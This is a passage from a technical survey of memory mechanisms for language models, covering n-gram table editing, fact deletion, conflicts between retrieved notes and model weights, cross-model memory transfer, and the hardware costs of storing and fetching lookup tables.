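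The penalty λ is larger for short and common phrases, which are more likely to appear in unrelated text. Solving for all the wordings at once matters because they often share phrases, and each phrase can have only one update.

The table gives results on CounterFact after 2,000 edits. The last column shows how often the model still preferred the right answer for other people and things. MoEEdit changes the weights of experts, and "direct training" learns updates for exact phrases by ordinary gradient descent.

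| Method | Edited wording | New wordings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Direct training, one wording | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Direct training, five wordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit, one wording | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit, five wordings | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Keeping the changes in phrase-specific updates protects other subjects far better than changing the experts, however the updates are calculated. Most of the improvement on new wordings comes from including more wordings in the edit. But the scoring is lenient, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

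Edits can still fail when a question is reworded. About 98% of the test paraphrases contained at least one phrase updated for the fact being tested, and the other 2% accounted for half of the failures. For example, a question that describes Darrieux without naming her would contain none of the updated phrases.

The same limitation shows up in inference. In one test, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the head of state of the United Kingdom. The model then has to name the head of state of Santos's country. The question never mentions the United Kingdom, so the second update can't take effect until the model writes that name itself. The model got 9.5% of such two-step questions right when it answered directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 12.6% for the best rival method. On four-step questions, it got 15.1%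 right with reasoning.

Other knowledge survived fairly well. After the 2,000 edits, 3.2% of previously correct answers about other subjects became wrong, nearly always in prompts that contained an updated phrase. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. But none of these tests cover other facts about the edited subject. An update applies at every mention of "Danielle Darrieux", whatever the question, so an edit to her mother tongue could also change the birthplace the model gives for her. Cai and colleagues partly guard against this by penalizing changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", but this covers only a small part of what the model might know about her.

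The 2,000 edits required 9,253 updates of 3,072 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 28 kilobytes per fact, hundreds of times more than a sentence of text.

Other teams write to the tables of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trains the hashed rows that the new text selects, so a change can also affect other phrases that hash to the same rows. *Delta N-gram* (2026) uses a network with 4 million parameters, trained beforehand, to compute what to write as the model reads. This avoids running gradient descent for each new document.

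### A pool that forgets at random

MemoryLLM, a 2024 design by Yu Wang and colleagues, also writes without training. Each layer has a pool of N memory vectors that attention can read together with the current text. To store a new passage, the model processes it alongside some of the existing memory vectors and stores the last K hidden states at each layer as new memory vectors. It then deletes K old vectors at random to keep the pool the same size.

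Each old vector therefore survives an update with probability 1 − K/N. After u further updates, the expected share of a passage's vectors still in the pool is

(1 − K/N)ᵘ ≈ e^(−uK/N)

If the pool has 1,000 vectors and each update replaces 50, about 60% of a passage's vectors remain after ten updates, 36% after 20 and less than 1% after 100. Doubling the pool roughly halves the rate of decay. Recall may not decline at the same rate, because a fact may be recoverable from any one of several vectors or may require many of them. Deleting the oldest vectors first would instead keep all of a passage's vectors for 19 updates and remove them all at the twentieth.

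M+, a 2025 extension, moves the deleted vectors to a larger store and trains a search network to bring back the relevant ones. In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a memory bank that depends on the query. Old text stays available for longer, but M+ has to store more vectors.

Random decay is a poor way to remove a particular fact. The operator can't choose when the fact will disappear, and because the model reads old vectors while computing new ones, it may copy the fact into the new vectors before the old ones are gone.

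### What deletion leaves behind

If an operator deletes a passage from a text datastore and updates the index, the search program can no longer return it. Deletion is harder in every other kind of memory. But deleting a passage removes a fact from the system only if no other passage states it and the model didn't learn it in training. Most models train on much the same public text that operators put into datastores. Even Co-LMLM, whose training skips the facts it can look up, could still answer some questions with lookup disabled.

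Editing an n-gram table also overrides the old fact without erasing it. After 2,000 edits, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for one fact at a time, fewer than five updates on average. Of the 5,850 prompts on which the model had favoured the new answer, it no longer did so on 5,228, and on average it again preferred the original answer. Switching off the same number of other updates had no effect. A bad correction is therefore easy to undo, but the method is unsuitable for removing private information, because anyone who has the model's files can remove the updates.

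The table compares what deletion involves in each kind of memory.

| Memory | How to remove a fact | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text datastore | Delete the passage | Other passages, and anything the model learned in training |
| Key-value bank | Delete the passage's vectors | The same, and the original text if the operator keeps it |
| Memory layer | Train the relevant slots again | Traces in other slots and layers |
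| Exact n-gram updates | Delete the updates | The answer from before the edit |
| MemoryLLM's pool | Wait for random deletion | Copies in newer vectors |
| Fixed-size state, as in MemT-1.0 | Reset the whole state | Anything the model learned in training |

### When the memory and the weights disagree

A correct note in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gave notes with updated facts to five open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and measured three kinds of error. In the museum example, a model might ignore the note and answer Leeds, misapply the note and place a different museum in York, or choose the old note if it is still in the datastore.

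When models' weights held the old answer, they ignored a note giving the new one in 4.9% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. They also misapplied the note on 5.3% to 24.3% of CounterFact questions about other subjects that they could answer correctly without it. When the datastore held both the old and new versions, Qwen3-8B gave the outdated value in 53% of its answers about revised facts.

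The first figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary updates. CounterFact's notes are false, so a model that ignores one may be giving the true answer. It might more readily accept a believable note about a museum's move. The test for misapplied notes is also artificial, because it puts a note in the prompt even when the question is about something else, but real searches return irrelevant notes too. Of the questions about other subjects that Qwen3-8B answered correctly without notes, it still answered only 64.9% correctly when it used ordinary keyword search over 300 notes.

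Editing the weights to agree with the note raises the rate of misapplication in most of the models, to as much as 49%. The edit makes models more likely to use the note when it applies, but also more likely to give the same answer to related questions.

The team's remedy, TASK, attaches an address and two trained vectors to each note. The address is a vector a that responds to the internal activity a subject's name produces in one of the feed-forward layers. For a question x, the software calculates

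r(x) = the largest value of a·k over the tokens of x

where k is the vector of slot scores inside that feed-forward layer. If r(x) is above a threshold, the software shows the note and adds a vector to the residual stream that makes the model more likely to accept it. Otherwise it hides the note. In tests where an irrelevant note has to stay in the prompt, it adds the other vector, which pushes the model towards the answer it would give without the note. The vectors hold none of the facts themselves. Without the notes, the model gave the new answer 1.7% of the time, about as often as the unmodified model.

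With TASK, models returned to the old answer in at most 1.5% of cases. In the test with 300 notes, hiding the notes that failed the address check raised the share of answers that stayed right from 64.9% to 96.9%, so better filtering is enough to fix much of the problem. The two trained vectors didn't raise this share further, but they raised correct use of relevant notes in new wordings from 82.2% to 89.3%. Preparing each memory takes about half a minute on a GPU, and the team tested at most 3,000 memories.

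Outdated notes can simply be retired. In a small test with 50 revised facts and ordinary keyword search, this cut outdated answers from 50.7% to 0.7%. Recognizing which notes are outdated is harder. When the models made this decision themselves, Qwen3-8B missed 14% of real updates. In collections with many facts per subject, Llama-3.1-8B retired 34% of the memories even though they were still correct.

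*Mixture-of-Memories* uses a separate classifier, rather than the language model, to decide once per question whether to use the stored answer. If the classifier accepts the answer, the system gives each of its tokens a weight of 0.8, which outranks any token the model predicts. The model therefore can't override an accepted answer, and if that answer is wrong, the system copies the mistake word for word.

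Coding agents can also rely too heavily on their memories. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that agents solved in all three attempts without memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failed attempts in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The agents tended to treat an earlier solution as the answer instead of checking whether it fitted the current task. Some kept following it even after finding evidence against it.

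### Lending a memory to another model

If one model could read a table trained with another, developers wouldn't have to train a new memory for every model. Memory layers are poorly suited to sharing because their addresses depend on the model's hidden states. Any model that uses an n-gram table's hashing rule can find the same rows, though the model still has to learn how to use the vectors it reads.

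科技行者's *借来的记忆* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, describes a direct test. The paper behind it is probably *Cross-Model Memory Transfer via Target-Side Reader Adaptation* by Mingyuan Li and colleagues (August 2026). The team trained an Engram table with one model, froze it, and attached it to another frozen model. They then trained only a small reader, the module that converts the retrieved vectors for the second model. Models split text into tokens differently, so the team computed the addresses from whole words, after removing differences in capitals and accents.

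Perplexity fell by 1.6% to 15.7% in all nine combinations of three source and three target models. The models' internal similarity didn't predict the size of the drop. Perplexity fell by 1.6% for a pair of Pythia models with a CKA similarity of 0.595, and by 10.6% for a Pythia model and TinyLlama, which had a similarity of 0.013.

Lower perplexity alone doesn't show that knowledge moved between models, because the reader adds its own trained weights, which could also lower perplexity. A question-answering test with a table moved from Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B separates the two effects better.

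| Mistral 7B with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 32.1 |
| The table, read through Llama's unchanged reader | 33.5 |
| An added feed-forward network the size of the new reader | 34.5 |
| The table, with a new reader at two layers | 38.5 |
| The same, but with the table's addresses shuffled | 32.5 |

The added feed-forward network had a lower perplexity than the borrowed table (7.4 against 8.7) but answered fewer questions correctly. Shuffling the addresses removed nearly all of the table's benefit, so the gain depended on finding the right rows. This is good evidence that the table held knowledge a second model could use, and that most of the benefit required a reader trained for that model. However, the table lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, by 0.2 to 0.8 points at all four model sizes tested.

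*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) found a similar benefit when a new model trains with a borrowed table from the start. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter table with a 7-billion-parameter model, then froze the table. A smaller model with a different tokenizer then trained with it and did better on most benchmarks than the same model without it. The experiment doesn't show how a borrowed table compares with a new one of the same size.

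Other kinds of memory can also move between models, with more help. *MIGRO* (2026) transfers a memory of long conversations from a Qwen model to Mistral 7B and then to Phi. On questions about those conversations, Mistral scored 45.5 with the transferred memory and 45.2 with one rebuilt for it, and Phi scored about 49.7 either way. Each transfer saved 740 passes through the receiving model.

*LatentPort* (2026) transfers the internal state that Qwen3.5-4B has built up while reading a text to Qwen3.5-9B, which hasn't read it. A trained translator converts the attention keys and values in this state, and the software copies the matrices from the recurrent layers directly. The larger model's loss on the next part of the text was 3.25 with no state and 2.29 with the transferred state, compared with 2.16 when it read the text itself. The smaller model's loss was 2.31, so switching to the larger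 model was barely better than letting the smaller one continue. The two models come from the same family and have states of identical shape, which makes this an unusually easy case.

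## Where the memory is kept and what a lookup costs

Reading a few table rows adds almost nothing to a model's FLOPs, so a comparison at equal FLOPs barely accounts for lookups. But an operator still needs hardware to hold the tables, and every lookup takes time to fetch data from it. That time depends mainly on how much data the model reads, in how many separate pieces, and from what kind of memory.

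### Little arithmetic, many small reads

An Nvidia H200 GPU can do about 200 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory. Scaling a value from a memory slot and adding it to a sum takes about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the read time.

The table gives rough figures for current servers. The speeds are those at which one GPU can read large blocks.

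| Where the data is | Typical size | Speed for large reads | Delay for one small read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 141 gigabytes (H200) to 288 gigabytes (B300) | 4.8 to 8 terabytes per second | Under 1 microsecond |
| Host memory | 1 to 4 terabytes per server | About 64 gigabytes per second over a PCIe 5 link | A few microseconds |
| Solid-state drive | 4 to 30 terabytes or more per drive | Up to 14 gigabytes per second | 50 to 100 microseconds |

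Table lookups are much slower than these speeds because the rows are short and scattered. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports lookup times for the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with each row compressed to 66 bytes. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 196,608 rows, or about 13 megabytes. An H200 fetched and decoded them in 0.19 milliseconds from its own memory and 6.54 milliseconds from host memory. Fetching 13 megabytes as one continuous block would take about 0.003 milliseconds from its own memory and 0.2 milliseconds from host memory.

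*Let the Gate Decide* reports that reading a row from host memory takes about 20 nanoseconds on average, whether the row is 32 or 128 bytes long. Because many reads run at once, this average is far shorter than the delay for a single read. For rows this short, total read time depends more on the number of reads than on their length.

### The bytes behind one token

Each row of the memory tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 256 one-byte numbers and 8 bytes of scale factors, for a total of 264 bytes. The two modules each read 24 rows per token, so together they read 48 × 264 = 12,672 bytes. The tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files, and the modules read about one sixteen-millionth of the tables for each token.

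An expert in the same model is far larger. According to the dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it has three matrices of 5,120 by 2,304 weights, or 35.4 million weights in total. The model's file size implies about 4.5 bits per weight, so one expert takes up about 20 megabytes.

A product-key layer falls in between. The original design reads 128 values per token, each as wide as the hidden state. At DeepSeek's width of 5,120 and two bytes per number, that would be 1.3 megabytes. Engram reads much less because it stores short rows and expands them to full width with a trained matrix that all tokens share.

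| What the model reads for one token | Bytes | Separate pieces | What determines the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table rows, both modules | 12.7 kilobytes | 48 | The last few tokens |
| Values of one product-key layer | 1.3 megabytes | 128 | The hidden state at that layer |
| One expert | 20 megabytes | 3 matrices | The hidden state at that layer |
| All routed experts, when generating | 4.7 gigabytes | 240 experts | The hidden state at each layer |

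Processing many tokens together greatly reduces the amount of expert weight data the GPU reads per token. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, each routed expert processes 128 on average, so reading its weights comes to about 150 kilobytes per token. This is still 12 times as much as all of a token's table rows, but the GPU reads the weights in long blocks and does a lot of arithmetic with each byte.

An operator can also move the tables out of GPU memory much more easily than the experts, because generating a token requires far less data from the tables. Copying 4.7 gigabytes of experts over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link would take at least 74 milliseconds for a single token, while reading 48 table rows takes microseconds.

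In the tests in *Let the Gate Decide*, fetching the rows for 8,192 tokens from GPU memory took 3.1 milliseconds per module. The rows must then be multiplied by the key and value matrices, which took 7.4 milliseconds per module. The whole model took about 640 milliseconds to process those tokens, so fetching for both modules took about 1% of the time.

### Fetching rows before the model needs them

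When a user submits a prompt, the serving software can work out every row number in it before the first layer runs. It can then copy the rows from host memory while the GPU computes the layers below each module. A router or a set of trained keys can't select anything until the hidden state reaches its layer, so the fetch can't start earlier. (UltraMem gets some overlap another way, by adding the result of a lookup back a few layers later.)

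Cheng and colleagues describe a conflict between speed and quality. A deeper module gives the software more time to fetch its rows, but they found that a single module worked best at layer 2, where the transfer can overlap with only one layer's computation. A table at the input layer leaves no time for the fetch. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has modules at layers 2 and 15, so only the first has little time.

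There is less time during generation. Every n-gram ends with the newest token, so the software can't compute any of that token's 48 row numbers until the model has sampled it. The software then has to fetch the first 24 rows while layer 1 runs. If the model generates 50 tokens per second for each user, a step lasts 20 milliseconds and each of the 40 layers takes about half a millisecond. At 20 nanoseconds per row, fetching 24 rows for each of 512 users would take about a quarter of a millisecond, so host memory should be fast enough. A solid-state drive would have much less margin.

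Speculative decoding may help a little. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small network drafts up to five tokens, which the main network checks in one pass. The software can request the rows for all the drafted tokens together, although it still has to wait for the draft.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much keeping a table in host memory slows a model down. They added a 100-billion-parameter table at layer 2 of two dense models and ran them on an Nvidia H800 with 512 sequences of 100 to 1,024 tokens. Throughput fell from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second (1.9%) with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 6,316 to 6,140 (2.8%) with an 8-billion-parameter model.

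The test was strict in that it had no cache for common rows, so every row had to cross the link from host memory. The models without a table also skipped Engram's own arithmetic, so the transfer accounts for only part of the loss. But the test had only one Engram module, and it used dense models to avoid the traffic between GPUs that experts cause. In a large MoE model, that traffic might compete with the table rows for the same links.

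According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek kept the tables in GPU memory instead of host memory while the model generated text for reinforcement learning, because host memory was running short.

### Reading more bits where the gate is large

Operators can also make the tables smaller. The simplest way is to store every number with fewer bits, but at one bit per number the DeepSeek model loses 3.9 points on PopQA, mostly on obscure subjects. *Let the Gate Decide* introduces GateRQ, a method that reads some rows more precisely than others.

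GateRQ stores each row in up to three levels. The first is a rough version with one bit per number. The second stores a one-bit correction to the remaining error, and the third corrects the error left after the second. In DeepSeek's tables, the squared error is 26.9% of the row's squared length after one level, 7.2% after two and 1.9% after three. The first level stays in GPU memory and the corrections go to host memory.

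For each lookup, the model reads the first level and computes the gate from it. The rough version is good enough for this, since the resulting gates have a correlation of at least 0.989 with the original ones. The software then estimates how much an error in the row would matter:

importance = G × τ × ‖e‖²

Here G is the sum of the squared gates over the four branches, τ measures how strongly the value matrix amplifies rows from that table, and ‖e‖ is the length of the row vector. Lookups with the highest importance get the corrections. At an average of 1.50 bits per number, 41% of lookups read the second level. At 2.10 bits, 60% read the second level and 38% also read the third.

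Giving extra precision to the rows read most often, as recommendation systems usually do, works badly here because common phrases tend to have small gates. At 1.50 bits, choosing lookups by frequency scored 49.5 on PopQA, slightly worse than choosing them at random (49.8). GateRQ scored 51.4, compared with 52.4 for the original tables.

The table shows throughput and memory for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight GPUs with 32,000-token prompts. Throughput is in generated tokens per second, with 64 or 128 requests at a time, and memory is in gibibytes.

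| How the tables are stored | GPU memory, per GPU | Host memory | 64 requests | 128 requests | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8-bit, in GPU memory | 23.6 | 0 | 228 | 350 | 52.4 |
| Original 8-bit, in host memory | 0 | 188.7 | 253 | 460 | 52.4 |
| GateRQ, 1.50 bits | 3.0 | 25.8 | 254 | 459 | 51.4 |
| GateRQ, 2.10 bits | 3.0 | 48.6 | 255 | 458 | 52.2 |
| All three levels, in GPU memory | 9.1 | 0 | 256 | 465 | 52.2 |

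GateRQ raised throughput by 11% to 31% compared with keeping the original tables in GPU memory, because it frees space for a KV cache about eight times as large, which lets the server work on more requests at once. Moving the original tables to host memory had the same effect, but GateRQ needs much less host memory.

The last row of the table weakens the case for GateRQ. Keeping all three levels in GPU memory was as fast and accurate as GateRQ at 2.10 bits, required no host memory and made the gate ranking unnecessary. It used 6 gibibytes more per GPU, which made no difference here but would matter on a machine with less free GPU memory. These are single runs, and the accuracy figures come from a separate emulation of the same reading rule.

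GateRQ also works best with many tokens in a batch. If a batch has only one token, all the lookups in a module share the same gates, so the ranking depends only on the rows and the tables they come from. For batches below about 300 to 500 tokens, the extra exchange of data between GPUs makes GateRQ slower than the original tables.

### Two bits for every row

The method that Han and colleagues published in October 2026 compresses every row the same way. It uses two bits per number, plus one 16-bit scale per row that restores the row's original length. To preserve more accuracy at two bits, it chooses the numbers in a row jointly, as a path through a fixed set of allowed sequences called a trellis (GateRQ's main version also uses a trellis). Each row is a separate 66-byte record, so the model can decode it without reading neighbouring rows.

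This reduces DeepSeek's tables from 203 to 51 gigabytes. The compression takes about 12 GPU-hours and requires no retraining. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell from 44.2 to 43.7, and its average over 40 tasks rose from 79.8 to 79.9. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's scores changed just as little. LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose tables feed the input layer, lost more. Its HumanEval score fell from 68.9 to 63.4, a loss of nine problems out of 164.

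Plain rounding to two bits also did well on most tasks, scoring 43.1 on PopQA with DeepSeek's model. The trellis's advantage is clearer in the predicted probabilities, where the KL divergence from the original model was 41% to 63% lower than with rounding. An operator who cares only about benchmark scores may not notice much difference.

We can't easily tell whether GateRQ or the uniform two-bit code is more accurate, because the two teams used different PopQA samples and prompts. At 1.50 bits read, GateRQ stores about 54 gigabytes in total, close to the two-bit tables' 51, and lost 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 for the two-bit code. At 2.10 bits read, it lost 0.2 points but stores 78 gigabytes. The teams agree about frequency, though. When Han and colleagues gave common rows more bits in Qwen's tables, predictions improved on web text, where they had counted the frequencies, but got worse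 on code and on text in other languages.

Smaller tables help most when GPU memory is nearly full. On four H200s, the main network takes roughly 77 of each GPU's 141 gigabytes and the original tables take another 51, which leaves about 13 for everything else. Processing eight prompts of 4,096 tokens took 65 seconds with the original tables and 13 seconds with either a two-bit or a four-bit version, so most of the delay came from lack of space. On eight GPUs, the two-bit tables changed the time per step by at most 2.4% when memory was plentiful, but they allowed at least 2,048 sequences to be generated at once, compared with 1,024 with the original tables.

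### Tables on a solid-state drive

A drive is much cheaper per gigabyte than host memory, but it usually reads at least 4 kilobytes at a time, about 15 times the length of a DeepSeek row. This is tolerable for prompts, because processing 8,192 tokens in 0.64 seconds requires reading about 614,000 rows per second, and the fastest drives can do two or three million random reads per second. With a prompt, the software also knows all the addresses in advance.

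Caching the most common rows would reduce reads from the drive. Han and colleagues found that 1% of the rows in DeepSeek's tables, about 2 gigabytes, receive 35% of the reads on English web text. The other 65% would still go to the drive, and a cache chosen from English text would do worse in other languages. In the sample for *Let the Gate Decide*, 43% of the two-token lookups on Chinese text went to rows that never appeared in the mostly English text used to count how often rows are read.

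In *TF-Engram*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a drive during generation, with a different kind of table. They collected phrases from web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers and turned each one into a vector with a ready-made text-embedding program. The program belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the language model, which may help the vectors fit. Every phrase has its own entry, so there are no hash collisions, and the entries need no training. A table of 100 million phrases takes 216 gigabytes. The drive holds all of it, and host memory and GPU memory cache the most frequently used entries.

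The model, Qwen3-0.6B, ran on a workstation with one RTX 5090 GPU. It generated 481 tokens per second without a table and 439 with the table on the drive. Each token therefore took about 0.2 milliseconds longer, roughly the time of two to four reads from a drive.

To hide this delay, Ma and colleagues start fetching before the next token is known. An extra output layer partway through the network predicts the next token early. While the remaining layers run, the software fetches entries for the phrases that the 64 or 128 most likely tokens would complete. With 128 candidates, speed recovered to 462 tokens per second, 4% below the model without a table. Most of the prefetched entries go unused, since only one of the 128 tokens can come next.

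The table raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4, compared with 58.7 for a LoRA adapter of similar size. The score also varied with the layer used for the early guess, even though that guess is only supposed to decide what to fetch. Perhaps the model skips entries that arrive too late, in which case a slower drive would lower accuracy as well as speed.

A larger model spends longer on each token, so a delay of 0.2 milliseconds would matter less. But a server with hundreds of users would send the drive hundreds of times as many reads, and this test ran under a far lighter load.

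### What training adds

Training has to write to the tables as well as read them. Adam stores two extra numbers for each parameter. For DeepSeek's 196 billion table parameters, at four bytes per number, these would take about 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 11 H200s. DeepSeek's replacement for Adam needs half as much.

No single GPU can hold the full tables, so DeepSeek splits them by row across a group of GPUs. In a larger group, each GPU stores less, but its lookups must reach more machines. DeepSeek also splits the optimizer state for each part of a table among the GPUs in different groups that hold copies of that part.

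At each training step, every GPU fetches rows that other GPUs hold and later sends back the gradients for those rows. DeepSeek trains on 100.6 million tokens per step. At 12.7 kilobytes per token, the rows sent in one direction total about 1.3 terabytes, counting repeats, and the gradients for the same rows travel in the other direction.

Fixed addresses also let each group of layers request the rows for its whole batch before it starts computing, and send the gradients after the main network has finished its backward pass. DeepSeek schedules both transfers to run during the vision encoder's computation. A memory layer with trained keys has to make these exchanges in the middle of the forward and backward passes, because it must compute its queries before it can select slots.

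### Searching text

Text retrieval makes fewer lookups, but each one takes longer. English Wikipedia, about 18 gigabytes of plain text, splits into 39 million passages of 128 tokens. An index that stores a vector of 1,024 two-byte numbers for each passage takes 80 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the text. Compressing each vector to 64 bytes reduces the index to 2.5 gigabytes, but the search ranks passages less accurately.

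An approximate search through an index of this size in host memory usually takes a few milliseconds, and turning the question into a vector with a small embedding model takes a few more. Processing the retrieved passages often takes longer than the search. Five passages add 640 tokens to the prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed about 12,800 tokens per second on eight GPUs in the GateRQ tests, and at that speed the five passages take 50 milliseconds. A search over the public web can take a second or more.

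Search time matters little for a system that searches once per question, since generating an answer of 500 tokens takes ten seconds at 50 tokens per second. A kNN-LM searches once for every token it generates. At 5 milliseconds per search, the same answer would take 2.5 seconds longer, and each search can't start early because its query is the hidden state near the top of the network. RETRO needs only about eight searches for 500 tokens, because it retrieves once every 64 tokens.
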